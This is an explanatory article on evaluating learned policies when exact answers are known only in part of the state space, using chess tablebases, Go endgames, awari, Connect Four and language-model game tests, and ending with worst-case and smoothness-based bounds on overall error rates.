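# Grading learned policies when correct behavior is known only in part of the state space

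## What it means to grade a policy with only some of the answers

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error, and OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction to the field, uses it in this sense. The rule is now usually a trained neural network, sometimes combined with a search procedure. Nobody can tell from a network's internals whether it chooses well, so somebody has to grade its choices, but graders rarely have all the answers. A hospital knows only how its patients fared under the treatments they received, a software team can run only the tests it has written, and an expert can mark only the work she understands. The policy also acts in situations that these graders cannot grade.

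Chess gives the cleanest example. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program whose neural network learned the game from millions of games of self-play. A *state* is a situation in which the policy must act, so for Leela it is a position with Leela to move. The policy is whatever turns that position into a move. (Chess programmers often use "policy" more narrowly, for the part of the network that proposes moves before any search. In the wider sense used here, the network alone and the network with search are two policies, and they earn separate grades, as they did when Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela's endgame play.)

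*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, states that in chess openings and middlegames, "No human or computer knows what perfect play is". For positions with seven or fewer pieces, including kings, databases called tablebases list the outcome under best play. A tablebase is an *oracle*, a source of answers that the grader treats as correct. The *known region* is the set of states for which the grader has the right action or can check the chosen one. All other states form the *unknown region*.

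Magnus Carlsen's win over Ian Nepomniachtchi in game 6 of the 2021 World Championship reached seven pieces at move 115 and ended 21 moves later, according to Chess.com's page *Tablebase*. Anyone with a tablebase can grade those last moves exactly and identify the one that turned a draw into a loss. For most of the earlier moves, the best available grade is a strong chess program's estimate.

### Coverage and the error rate

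A policy visits some states more often than others. Its *visit distribution* describes how often it visits each state when in use. *Coverage*, written q, is the share of those visits that fall in the known region.

Coverage counts visits rather than possible states, and this choice can change the result greatly. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess site Lichess, describes a new set of tables for eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. These make up 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players actually reach, since a game starts with eight such pawn pairs and at least one tends to survive.

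An oracle's coverage also depends on which positions are visited, and on whether the grader counts games or moves. Haworth (2013), in *Chess endgame news*, found that 8.3% of the games in a large database reached a seven-piece position. The figure was 12.6% at that year's World Cup and 49.3% among composed chess puzzles, which are often set in the endgame. The oracle is the same in each case and only the visit distribution differs. These are also shares of games, while a grader of moves needs the share of moves, which is much smaller. Carlsen and Nepomniachtchi played about 15% of their very long game with seven pieces or fewer. If every game that reached seven pieces spent 15% of its moves there, and all games were equally long, the oracle would cover a little over 1% of the moves in the database, as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

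Now let E be the policy's total error rate, the share of all its decisions that are wrong. Every decision falls either in the known region or in the unknown one, so E is a weighted average of the error rates in the two:

E = q·e_K + (1 − q)·e_U

Here e_K is the error rate over visits to the known region, and e_U is the error rate over visits to the unknown region. Graders measure e_K. They can often measure q too, because that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In chess, for example, they only need to check whether the tables include each position. The difficulty is estimating e_U, because the correct answers in that region are unknown.

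Suppose a program errs on 0.1% of its endgame moves and q is 1%. If it errs equally often elsewhere, E is 0.1%. If it errs on 2% of its moves elsewhere, E is 1.98%, about twenty times as high, but the endgame grade is the same. Grading another million endgame positions would make the estimate of e_K more precise but would not reduce this uncertainty about E. In the second case, eliminating every endgame error would lower E only from 1.981% to 1.980%.

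A policy's skill alone doesn't justify assuming that e_U is close to e_K, even though the same policy produces both. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used tablebases to grade millions of moves by human players, and sorted the positions by the share of legal moves that were mistakes. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often in positions where 90% of legal moves were mistakes than ordinary amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. An error rate describes a policy on a particular set of states, so it means little unless we know the set. Without any assumption about e_U, a grader can still give a range for E, but with coverage this low the range is very wide.

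A smaller problem is how to weight positions when computing e_K. Haque, Wei and Müller ran Leela on every legal position in the endgames they chose and counted each once. Anderson and colleagues took positions from recorded games, so a position counted as often as players reached it. Both methods give a correct error rate for the known region, but the formula should use only a rate weighted by how often the graded policy visits each position. If each position counts once, thousands of errors in positions that never arise can outweigh an error in one that arises every week.

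### Three ways answers come to exist

Answers can come from computation, from observation or from judgment. Chess has all three, and each leaves a different kind of gap.

The makers of a tablebase compute it by starting from finished games and working backward through the rules. This gives them the value of every legal move in every position covered, including moves that no one has ever played, so grading on those positions is as good as it can be. The positions left out are those that would take too much computation. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, almost a hundred times the number with seven, and Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". Coverage therefore depends on what is convenient to compute. The new tables cover positions with a pair of blocked pawns because neither pawn can promote without a capture first, so the makers can avoid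 solving a great many other endings beforehand. A grader can always tell whether a position is covered.

Answers are *observed* when someone acted and somebody recorded the outcome. A database of past games shows how White fared after a certain opening move, but not how White would have fared after moves nobody tried. A single state can therefore have a known outcome for one action and none for the alternatives. In medicine, a patient who received drug A has an outcome under drug A only, so a policy that would have prescribed drug B can't be graded on that patient, however much else is known about them. With observed answers, the known region is a set of state-action pairs, determined by the actions people took in the past. The answers are also noisy, since a player can win after a bad move and a patient can recover after a bad prescription.

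Finally, a person or a program can look at the chosen action and *judge* it. In chess, engines do this. They play far better than any human and can score any move in any position. Anderson and colleagues considered using engine scores to label mistakes across whole games, but decided against it. An engine may prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result, so the labels would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's peculiarities. Judgments are unreliable outside the judge's competence, and often nobody can tell where that competence ends. An engine gives a score even for positions it misreads. A test suite checks a program only on the cases its author thought of, and an expert reviewer may not notice that an argument is beyond her. Missing answers can therefore go unnoticed, as they would not under computation, and then even q is hard to count.

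### Wrong decisions, value lost and final results

To count errors, Anderson and colleagues use a definition from game theory. Every chess position has a *minimax value*, which is the outcome for the player to move (a win, a draw or a loss) if both sides play perfectly from there on. A move is an error if it makes that value worse for the player who makes it, for example by turning a won position into a drawn one or a drawn position into a lost one.

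If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, as in tournaments, the *value lost* by a move is the position's value before the move minus its value after, both from the mover's side. A correct move loses nothing, while an error loses half a point or a whole one. The error rate depends only on how many moves lose value, so a player who turns one win into a loss has a lower error rate than a player who turns two wins into draws, although both lose one point in total.

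This is easy to confuse because other fields use the same terms differently. In backgammon, "error rate" means value lost. *Checker play statistics*, a section of the manual for the free analysis program GNU Backgammon, defines the total error rate as the amount of equity (expected winnings) that a player gave up, and the rate per move as that total divided by the player's unforced moves. According to the manual, Snowie 4, another backgammon program, divides by all the moves of both players and so generally reports lower rates for the same play. Chess has a similar choice of denominator. Anderson and colleagues left out every position that was already lost, because no move in such a position can make the result worse. Including those positions would have made weak players who spent much of their time in lost endgames look more accurate than they were.

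The *final result* of an episode (one complete run, here one game) is a separate measure. In chess, each move either preserves the minimax value or shifts it against the mover, so White's final score equals the value of the starting position, minus everything White gave up along the way, plus everything Black gave up. In game 6 the seven-piece position was a draw, one move gave up half a point, and the result was a loss. Errors can also cancel. If White turns a win into a draw and Black then makes an error that restores the win, White wins as theory predicted and neither error shows in the result. Haworth listed six games from the 2013 World Cup in which the errors did not cancel, so the result differed from the theoretical value of a seven-piece position in the game: two draws that someone lost, three wins that ended as draws and one win that became a loss.

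Grading by results is attractive because it needs no oracle and a game's result depends on moves in both regions. Developers usually measure progress this way. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a chess program trained on a small budget, reports matches against the engine Stockfish with a fixed search allowance. Each opening is played twice with colours reversed, so that neither side benefits from the easier start. The paper's stated reason for using matches is that a network can fit its training examples well without playing stronger chess.

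A match, though, measures strength relative to an opponent. Two players who err constantly and equally will split their games, as will two perfect players. *Impartial Games* (2022) separates "champion" ability, which ratings from game results capture, from "expert" ability, which means finding the optimal moves. Its test case is Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps in which a simple formula gives all the winning moves. Checking a network's moves against that formula revealed a weakness that a rating alone could not have shown: with seven heaps, a network trained in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero chose moves almost indistinguishable from random ones. In dice games, luck also affects results, so GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* lists the actual result separately from the rating it computes from errors.

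The same accounting applies in a more general form outside two-player games. The *advantage* of an action is its expected value minus the value of following some reference policy in that state. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) restates Kakade and Langford's 2002 lemma that the gap in expected performance between two policies is a sum of such advantages, weighted by how often the policy being graded visits each state. If the reference is perfect play, a policy's total shortfall is the value it loses at each decision, summed over its visits. The value lost can therefore be split into known and unknown parts in the same way as E, with the same weights, but a final score alone cannot.

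A grader should also distinguish between an action that is wrong and one that is merely not the best. Several actions can be equally good, as OpenAI notes, so a grader who checks whether the policy picked the same move as a reference player will mark correct moves as errors. Haque and colleagues counted any move that preserved the outcome as correct, even if it was not the quickest way to win. This standard avoids having to choose a definition of "quickest", which has at least three meanings in tablebases: fewest moves to checkmate, to the next winning capture or promotion, or to the next capture or pawn move. Tables that use different definitions can give different best winning moves, but the set of winning moves is the same, apart from complications over the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

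Under the lenient standard, a program might get a perfect mark while turning a won position into a draw. This can happen if the oracle ignores the fifty-move rule and the program keeps the position won for fifty moves without making progress. Haque and colleagues left open how often Leela would run into this. Anderson and colleagues found that the drawing rules had a negligible effect on their own data, but they raised a subtler case. When two moves both keep the draw, one may set the opponent problems that people often fail to solve. A player who chooses the other move gives up real winning chances without making an error in the minimax sense.

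Chess has a natural threshold for counting a move as an error, because there are only three outcomes and a move either changes the outcome or doesn't. Most decisions have no such threshold. If one treatment gives a patient an 81% chance of recovery and another gives 80%, somebody must decide whether the second is wrong or only second best, and the error rate will depend on that decision. The value lost is one percentage point either way.

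## Grading game programs on solved positions

The backward computation that produces a tablebase is known as *retrograde analysis*. For king and rook against king, the steps are:

1. List every legal position of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position marked as lost, since the opponent then has to move from there.
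4. Mark a position as lost if the player has legal moves and all of them lead to positions marked as won.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until a full pass marks nothing new. The positions left over are draws, because neither player can force a win from them.

If Black captures the rook, only the kings remain and the game is a draw. In larger endings, captures and promotions lead to other endings, so programmers have to solve those first. The pass that marks a position also shows how long the forced win takes. With king and rook against king, the longest forced win takes 16 moves.

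The same method can solve a whole game if the game is small enough. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari is Solved*, applied it to awari, an African game in which two players sow 48 stones around twelve pits and capture them. They computed a separate database for each number of stones on the board. The databases cover 889 billion positions and took 51 hours to compute on 144 processors. They show that the game is a draw with perfect play.

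The marks are minimax values. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, always from the side of the player to move. If T(s, a) is the position that move a produces from position s, then the value of s is

v(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves a, of −v(T(s, a))

A move a in position s is correct if −v(T(s, a)) equals v(s), and a mistake if it is smaller. The minus sign converts the opponent's value into the mover's. The result can never be larger than v(s), because v(s) is the best value any move achieves. The grade doesn't depend on the opponent's skill, so a trap that turns a win or draw into a loss against correct play is a mistake even if the opponent falls for it.

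Graders can use a solver instead of a stored table. Connect Four has about 4.5 × 10^12 positions, and several recent papers grade programs with a solver by Pascal Pons that searches forward from whatever position it receives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that this solver gives the distance to the end of the game as well as the result. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) gives its scoring rule. An immediate win on the standard board scores (42 + 1 − m)/2, where m is the number of discs already played, and any other move scores minus the value of the position it leads to. Faster wins therefore score higher, and the same moves will earn different grades depending on whether the grader uses only the sign of the score or also penalises slow wins.

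An oracle can also contain errors. Garrido Merchán checked the tables for king and rook against king by comparing the number of positions with an independent computation and the 16-move maximum with a 1970 thesis. The precaution was reasonable, because one of the AI models in that study wrote a chess program and an oracle to check it, and neither allowed the lone king to capture an undefended rook. A check of every position for illegal moves found nothing wrong, and the error appeared only when the model played out whole games.

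### Exact error counts for Leela

Haque and colleagues had Leela Chess Zero choose one move in each of 20.7 million endgame positions. They tested a strong network and a weak one that had received only 60 updates since starting from random play. The positions came from three endings with three pieces and six with four. In the four-piece endings, each side had two pieces and winning chances.

A Leela network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the position's value. Without search, Leela plays the most probable move. With search, each step adds one new position to a tree of possible continuations, estimates its value and updates the averages for the moves that lead to it. The researchers tested both networks alone and with 400 search steps, and counted these mistakes:

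| Ending | Positions | Weak, alone | Weak, 400 steps | Strong, alone | Strong, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v. bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen v. bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook v. bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v. queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen v. rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook v. rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
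| Pawn v. pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn v. queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn v. rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across the six four-piece endings, the weak network erred in 10% of positions without search and 0.83% with it. The strong network erred in 0.23% without search and 0.0035% with it. With 1,600 search steps, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, only one of them in queen against rook.

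Even among these small endings, the error rate depends heavily on the choice of ending. The strong network alone erred once in about 9,600 positions with rook against rook, and once in about 230 with pawn against pawn. (The paper also gives separate percentages for won and drawn positions, but some of them conflict with the counts. It reports errors in 0.41% of won positions for pawn against rook at 400 steps, which would mean thousands of mistakes rather than 196.)

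Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by depth, which for a won position is the distance to mate. The network alone erred most at depths that few positions have, regardless of how long the win was. With search, the remaining mistakes in queen against rook were all in deep positions. This would be expected if the network is weakest on the kinds of positions it rarely saw in training and search corrects mistakes only when it can look far enough ahead, but the researchers didn't check how often each kind of position came up in training.

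Search sometimes replaced a correct move with a mistake. In one pawn ending, the strong network found the winning pawn advance without search, but searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 steps chose a king move that only draws. The winning line runs through positions that the network scores as almost equal until both pawns have promoted and the win becomes obvious. The search averaged those low estimates and returned to the right move only after about 2,700 steps.

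Haque and colleagues then took a random 1% sample of a five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The strong network erred in 1.857% of these positions without search, 0.086% with 400 search steps and 0.028% with 1,600. In one position, the network found a winning move without search, but the search chose drawing moves from step 37 until after step 80,000.

For the network alone, the error rate rose from 0.009% with three pieces to 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. With 1,600 steps, it rose from zero to 0.0004% and then to 0.028%. These increases may not be due only to the number of pieces, because the four-piece figure averages six endings, while the five-piece figure comes from a single ending that the researchers picked partly because its wins can be very long. A different five-piece ending might have given a much lower figure.

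### How the choice of positions sets the grade

Anderson and colleagues left out lost positions, and Haque and colleagues similarly left out every position in which all legal moves have the same result. This left 830,716 of the 1,214,165 legal positions in their five-piece sample to grade. Had they kept the others, the same mistakes would have given an error rate of 1.27% instead of 1.86%.

A grader can filter the positions further. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), which tests image-generating networks on Connect Four, keeps only "critical" positions, where the columns differ in value. It also has a hard test set that excludes positions with an immediate win or threat, so a player can't score well just by completing four in a row or blocking the opponent. All the positions come from games in which the players moved randomly up to 50% of the time, so the graded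 network might rarely reach such positions in its own games.

The effect is largest in a study of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Nobody can solve full-board Go in general, so *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the remaining fights don't affect one another. A solver can analyse each fight separately and then work out which to play in first, even when the full solution runs to more than 60 moves.

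One test set starts with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each, White is to move and wins by half a point with perfect play. Another 126 positions come from games in which a solver played out modified versions of nine such problems. With its strong network and a limit of 100 search visits, KataGo found a correct move in 73.6% of the original problems and 98.3% of the positions from the played-out games. Without search, the figures were 58.2% and 94.3%.

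The same program therefore erred on about one in four of the original problems and one in sixty of the positions in the larger, played-out set. Husna and Müller give two likely reasons. Many of the played-out positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original problems have one or two, so even a careless player would do better on the larger set. Each perfect move also settles part of the board, which makes the next position easier. The larger set is also less informative than its size suggests, since it consists of runs of similar positions from a few games. The original set has only 22 problems, so a single error changes the score by 4.5 percentage points.

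A stricter definition of a correct move lowers the grade again. In most of the played-out positions, one type of move improves the position more than any other. In the theory of such games, this type of move is said to have the best *incentive*. KataGo found a winning move in 97.6% of these positions, but a move with the best incentive in only 85%. It had apparently learned to find a winning move, but not exactly how much each move is worth.

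More search didn't reliably help. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400, and the strong network's accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one, because it rated winning and losing moves almost equally highly. In another, it gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, including the move that wins. When the estimates at the end of each line of play are this poor, extra search may only reinforce an error. A grade therefore applies to a program at a particular search limit, and a grader can't assume that the program will do at least as well at a higher one.

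KataGo also scores higher on single moves than on whole games, because one mistake is enough to lose a game decided by half a point. In matches against the solver from the played-out positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time with 500 visits per move.

### An oracle that the program has already used

In all these tests, the program chose its own moves and only the grader looked up the answers. If the program can look them up too, its grade is no evidence of how well it plays where it can't, as the history of awari shows.

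In 2000, the programs Marvin and Softwari played eight games at the Computer Olympiad in London. Both had a complete database of positions with 34 stones or fewer. The organisers stopped each game when it reached the database, because both programs would have played the rest perfectly. Observers expected the earlier play to be nearly perfect too. A grader with only this database would have found that both programs had an error rate of zero in the positions it covered.

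Two years later, Romein and Bal could check the moves the programs had played, all with more than 34 stones on the board. Marvin had played 82% of its moves correctly and Softwari 87%. Some of the errors came as early as the third move, from opening books the programmers had prepared.

Awari players count captured stones, and Romein and Bal marked a move as wrong if it gave up even one stone, whether or not it changed the winner. Marvin lost an average of 0.27 stones per move and Softwari 0.25, or between one and a half and two stones per wrong move. Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to the full database by about 27 stones to 21. For chess, Haque and colleagues counted only moves that changed the result between win, draw and loss. By that standard, the awari programs' error rates would be lower but still well above zero, since the lead changed hands several times.

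The perfect score below 35 stones didn't reveal this because it came from the database rather than the programs' skill. A program that played at random until 34 stones remained and then used the same database would also score perfectly. A grade is evidence about the unknown region only if good and bad policies would tend to earn different grades, and every policy with this database earns the same one. In terms of the earlier formula, the database sets e_K to zero and leaves e_U unchanged. This improves the program by lowering its total error rate to (1 − q)·e_U, but the grader learns nothing about e_U.

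Match results and published commentary were also poor evidence of correct play. Marvin won the match 4½–3½ and took the deciding game despite 13 wrong moves, although Softwari played more accurately over the match. The published commentary on the deciding game criticised one of Marvin's moves and recommended another, but according to the database, the criticised move was correct and the recommended one loses a stone.

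A program can also use an oracle indirectly, by training on its answers. The Connect Four networks in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* learned from 200,000 positions labelled by Pons's solver, and the same solver graded the networks. The training and test sets shared no duplicates or mirror images, so a good score shows that the networks can handle new positions of the same kind. But every training label came from the region that the solver covers. In a partly solved game, such a network would have no training labels from the unsolved part, and a good grade in the solved part could reflect the quality of the labels there.

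### One defender or all of them

Most of the tests above grade single moves. A grader can also test whether a policy achieves a result from a given position, and the answer then depends on the opponent's replies. Garrido Merchán measured this by asking language models to write out every parameter of a small game-playing network from the rules alone, without any training, and then comparing the networks with exact solutions.

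Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote a network for king and rook against king. In an exhaustive check of 175,168 positions, the network forced mate against every possible defence from 8.66% of them. Against one particular defender, it mated 61.79% of the time. A position fails the exhaustive check if even one Black reply leads the network to miss the mate, but a single defender makes only one reply at each turn and may never play the one that exposes the error. Even a defender that holds out as long as possible against perfect play doesn't necessarily choose the replies that this network handles worst.

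Garrido Merchán warns that the two percentages are not on the same scale, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything precisely. But the choice of test can change which of two networks scores higher. Opus 5 also wrote a network for king and queen against king, which scored 54.41% against a single defender and 29.16% against all defences. The rook network scored higher than the queen network in the first test but got less than a third of its score in the second.

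A grader that counts only mistakes can give a perfect score to a program that rarely wins. Another of the study's networks, which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for the queen ending, never allowed an avoidable stalemate or an avoidable capture of the queen in any of the 144,508 positions. These are the only ways to throw away the win in this ending, so its error rate was zero by the definition of a mistake used for Leela. Yet it gave mate in only 9.13% of 3,000 games against an opponent that always chose the most awkward reply. The other games reached a limit of three times the longest forced mate. Every move kept the win available, but only 39% of them brought mate closer. A grader needs an oracle that gives the distance to mate to detect this problem.

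Opus 5 also built versions of its networks that contained the full solution as a table, and these forced mate from every position in both endings. Like Marvin and Softwari below 35 stones, they played from a stored solution. Their perfect scores confirm that the table was copied correctly but are not evidence of how well they would play an ending that the table left out.

### Language models against exact solvers

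In 2026 several groups used solved games to grade general-purpose language models, which had learned from text rather than from self-play at one game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) scored smaller models move by move in tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, leaving out positions where every move is equally good. The share of correct moves ranged from 88% for GPT-5 nano to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. The three strongest models they tested, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, were almost perfect at tic-tac-toe and perfect at Nim.

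The same three models lost all 30 of their Connect Four games against a moderately strong search program, making about ten moves per game on average. Their near-perfect grades in two small solved games did not predict these losses. Rada and Lisý reported only game outcomes for Connect Four, because its game tree is too large for easy exact grading. Pons's solver could have graded the moves, so the limit of the known region here depended on the grader's tools rather than on what was possible to compute.

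Results alone can mislead as much with language models as they did in awari. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a small model that, after training, drew all 16 of its games against a much larger one. Only 77% of its moves across all its completed games were optimal. The untrained model has no comparable figure because it forfeited 121 of its 160 games, mostly before there was a finished game to grade. A score that covers only completed games leaves out what a policy does in the games it doesn't finish.

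Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, studied games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. Bad decisions in these games still win a fair share of hands, so they compared three small models with a near-exact solution at every decision. They looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the solution calls for different actions in different states. In 10 of them, the model played the same action in every state. Such a model still matches the solution wherever that action is right, so it will look competent if the graded states mostly call for it.

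Hidden information also changes what "correct" means. A player who doesn't know the opponent's cards has no single minimax value to preserve for the true position. Graders instead use an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new card games with betting, so that no model could have memorised the solutions, and solved 27 of them. They measured the value lost by a decision, which they call *regret*, as the expected chips it gives up compared with the best action when both sides play the rest of the deal at equilibrium.

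Shadarevian and colleagues scored 66,306 decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. However, a player can have zero regret at every decision and still not play perfectly. An equilibrium may require a player to mix two actions at random, for example by bluffing with a weak hand only some of the time. Either action then has zero regret, but an opponent can exploit a player who always picks the same one. They gave the models identical prompts ten times and found that none of them mixed actions as the equilibrium does. In these games, the best possible opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from GPT-6 Astra in this way, and 0.13 from the weakest models.

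The choice of games matters more. For the leading models as a group, the share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98% in the easiest third of the games to 93% in the hardest. For the weakest models, it fell from 89% to 69%. But the researchers could score only two of the 16 games in the hardest third, compared with 22 of the other 34. Most of the unscored games are too large to solve on one machine, and sampling from just one of the hardest turned up millions of distinct states. The exact grades therefore come mainly from games where the models are hard to tell apart. In the games where the models differ most, Shadarevian and colleagues could rank them only by having them play each other.

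## What can be concluded without assumptions about the ungraded states

The exact grades that Shadarevian and colleagues gave on solved games don't limit how often a model errs on the unsolved ones, but they do limit its error rate over all the games, since the solved games are part of the total. A grade in any known region limits the overall error rate in the same way, with no assumption about the unknown region.

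The idea comes from survey research, where some people never answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) traces it to 1954, when the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey asked how wrong a survey's average could be if nobody knew anything about the people who hadn't replied. Cochran later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. The economist Charles Manski began the formal analysis in 1989, and the results are often called Manski bounds.

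### The worst-case range

In the formula E = q·e_K + (1 − q)·e_U, the only unknown on the right is e_U, which must lie between 0 and 1 because it is a share. Putting in each extreme gives

q·e_K ≤ E ≤ q·e_K + (1 − q)

Suppose a policy makes 20% of its decisions in the known region and errs on 1% of them. If it never errs elsewhere, its overall error rate E is 20% × 1% = 0.2%. If it always errs elsewhere, E is 0.2% + 80% = 80.2%. The data are consistent with any value in this range, because two policies can choose the same actions throughout the known region and different actions everywhere else.

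Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, derive the same range for the average of any outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The range is as wide as the share of cases with no observed outcome, here 80 points, whatever the observed outcomes are. They note that recent US election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, which would make the range more than 98 points wide.

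It is much easier to show from a range like this that a policy fails than that it passes. At 20% coverage, a policy that erred on half its graded decisions would have an E of at least 10%, however well it did on the rest. But to show that E is at most 5% when e_K is 1%, the grader needs coverage of about 96%. Tablebases cover only about 1% of decisions in ordinary chess games, so the upper bound on E would be about 99% even if the policy made no errors in the endgames they cover.

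### Why more grading doesn't help

Graders usually check a sample of decisions, so e_K is uncertain too. If they find 10 errors in 1,000 graded decisions, a 95% confidence interval for e_K is roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and the range for E widens slightly, to between 0.1% and 80.4%. With a million graded decisions and the same share of errors, the range is 0.2% to 80.2%. The extra 999,000 grades remove nearly all the sampling error but narrow the range by only about 0.3 percentage points.

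The economist Tjalling Koopmans separated these two kinds of uncertainty in 1949 by asking what a researcher could conclude from perfect knowledge of the distribution that produces the observations, as if the sample were infinite. A quantity is *identified* if such knowledge would determine its value. In the example, e_K is identified, but E is only what Manski calls *partially identified*, because the data restrict it to a range narrower than 0 to 100%.

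Only information about the unknown region can narrow that range. It might be a different kind of data, as when a survey researcher looks up non-respondents' incomes in administrative records. Or suppose an oracle could grade 100 decisions drawn at random from the unknown region, and the policy got them all right. The grader could then conclude with 95% confidence that e_U is below about 3%, and therefore that E is below about 2.6%.

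The alternative is to make an assumption, usually that the ungraded cases resemble the graded ones, which statisticians call *missing at random*. This sets e_U equal to e_K and reduces the range to a single figure, 1%. Dominitz and Manski think the assumption's simplicity makes it attractive but gives no reason to believe it. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. A weaker assumption might be that e_U is at most five percentage points higher than e_K, which would put E between 0.2% and 5%.

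Some researchers find the assumption-free range nihilistic because it allows for the possibility that a competent policy is wrong every time it leaves the known region. Dominitz and Manski accept that the range can be unrealistically cautious, but not when researchers poorly understand why the answers are missing. In chess, researchers understand this well, because the tables stop at a certain number of pieces, but they have no reason to believe any particular figure for e_U.

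### What smoothness buys

A milder assumption is that similar states have similar error rates. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, used this idea to bound a policy's value when the recorded data lack some of the actions the policy would take. They split the value into a part that the data identify and a remainder. This split corresponds to the one between q·e_K and (1 − q)·e_U, so their method carries over to error rates.

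Let μ(x) be the policy's error rate in states with features x, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two sets of features. The *Lipschitz condition* requires that

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

for every pair of states, where L is the steepest slope allowed. Each graded state x′ then limits the error rate at an ungraded state x, which can't be higher than μ(x′) + L·d(x, x′) or lower than μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′). The grader keeps the tightest limits:

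- upper limit at x: the smallest value of μ(x′) + L·d(x, x′) over all graded x′, or 1 if that is smaller
- lower limit at x: the largest value of μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′) over all graded x′, or 0 if that is larger

We get the range for E by averaging these limits over the unknown region and adding the known part. Khan and colleagues proved that this is the tightest range the assumption allows. It doesn't require a large optimisation, because ungraded states don't tighten each other's limits. A route from a graded state through one ungraded state to a second ungraded state is never shorter than the direct route.

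To continue the example, suppose each state has a difficulty x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader has answers up to x = 0.2. The policy errs on 1% of decisions at every graded difficulty, and the slope is at most 0.5. Beyond 0.2, the error rate is at most 0.01 + 0.5·(x − 0.2), which reaches 41% for the hardest states. The ungraded states add at most 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8²/2 = 16.8% to E, and the graded ones add 0.2%. The upper bound is therefore 17%, down from 80.2%. The lower bound barely changes, because the error rate could fall to zero just past x = 0.2.

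The upper bound depends heavily on L. It is 4.2% when L is 0.1, 33% when L is 1 and 56% when L is 2, and it returns to 80.2% as L grows without limit. Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of L. They suggest starting from the standard the policy has to meet and working out how small L must be to guarantee it. In the example, E is certain to be below 5% only if L is below 0.125, and someone who knows the subject can then judge whether that is plausible.

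### Two tests with hidden answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on real datasets after hiding some of the answers. They used 1,299 examples from a yeast dataset, each belonging to one of four classes, and an action was a guess at the class. The graded policy drew its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities. The policy that produced the records did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 5%. They drew many samples from the dataset and counted how often the computed range contained the graded policy's true value, to within 0.01.

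With L = 5, the range succeeded in 71% of samples of 1,000 and 98% of samples of 10,000. The range that assumed no smoothness did about as well, with 75% and 99%. With L = 1, the success rate was 41% for samples of 1,000 and zero for samples of 3,000 or more. At those larger sizes, the fitted outcomes within the graded region were steeper than L = 1 allows, so no function could satisfy the assumption and there was no range to compute. The successes at L = 5 are weak evidence for smoothness because that assumption rules out very little. If two examples differ by 0.2 in a single feature, the outcome of one does not limit the outcome of the other.

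The other dataset records which news article Yahoo's front page featured for each visitor in May 2009, and whether the visitor clicked. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so the researchers could estimate the click rate of any policy and check the bounds against it. They kept 10,086 visits consistent with a policy that never showed certain articles to visitors who scored 0.5 or less on one feature. They used these records to evaluate policies with lower cut-offs, from 0.4 down to 0.25. As the cut-off fell, the share of visits at which these policies might show an article that the records could not cover rose from 4.3% to 16.8%.

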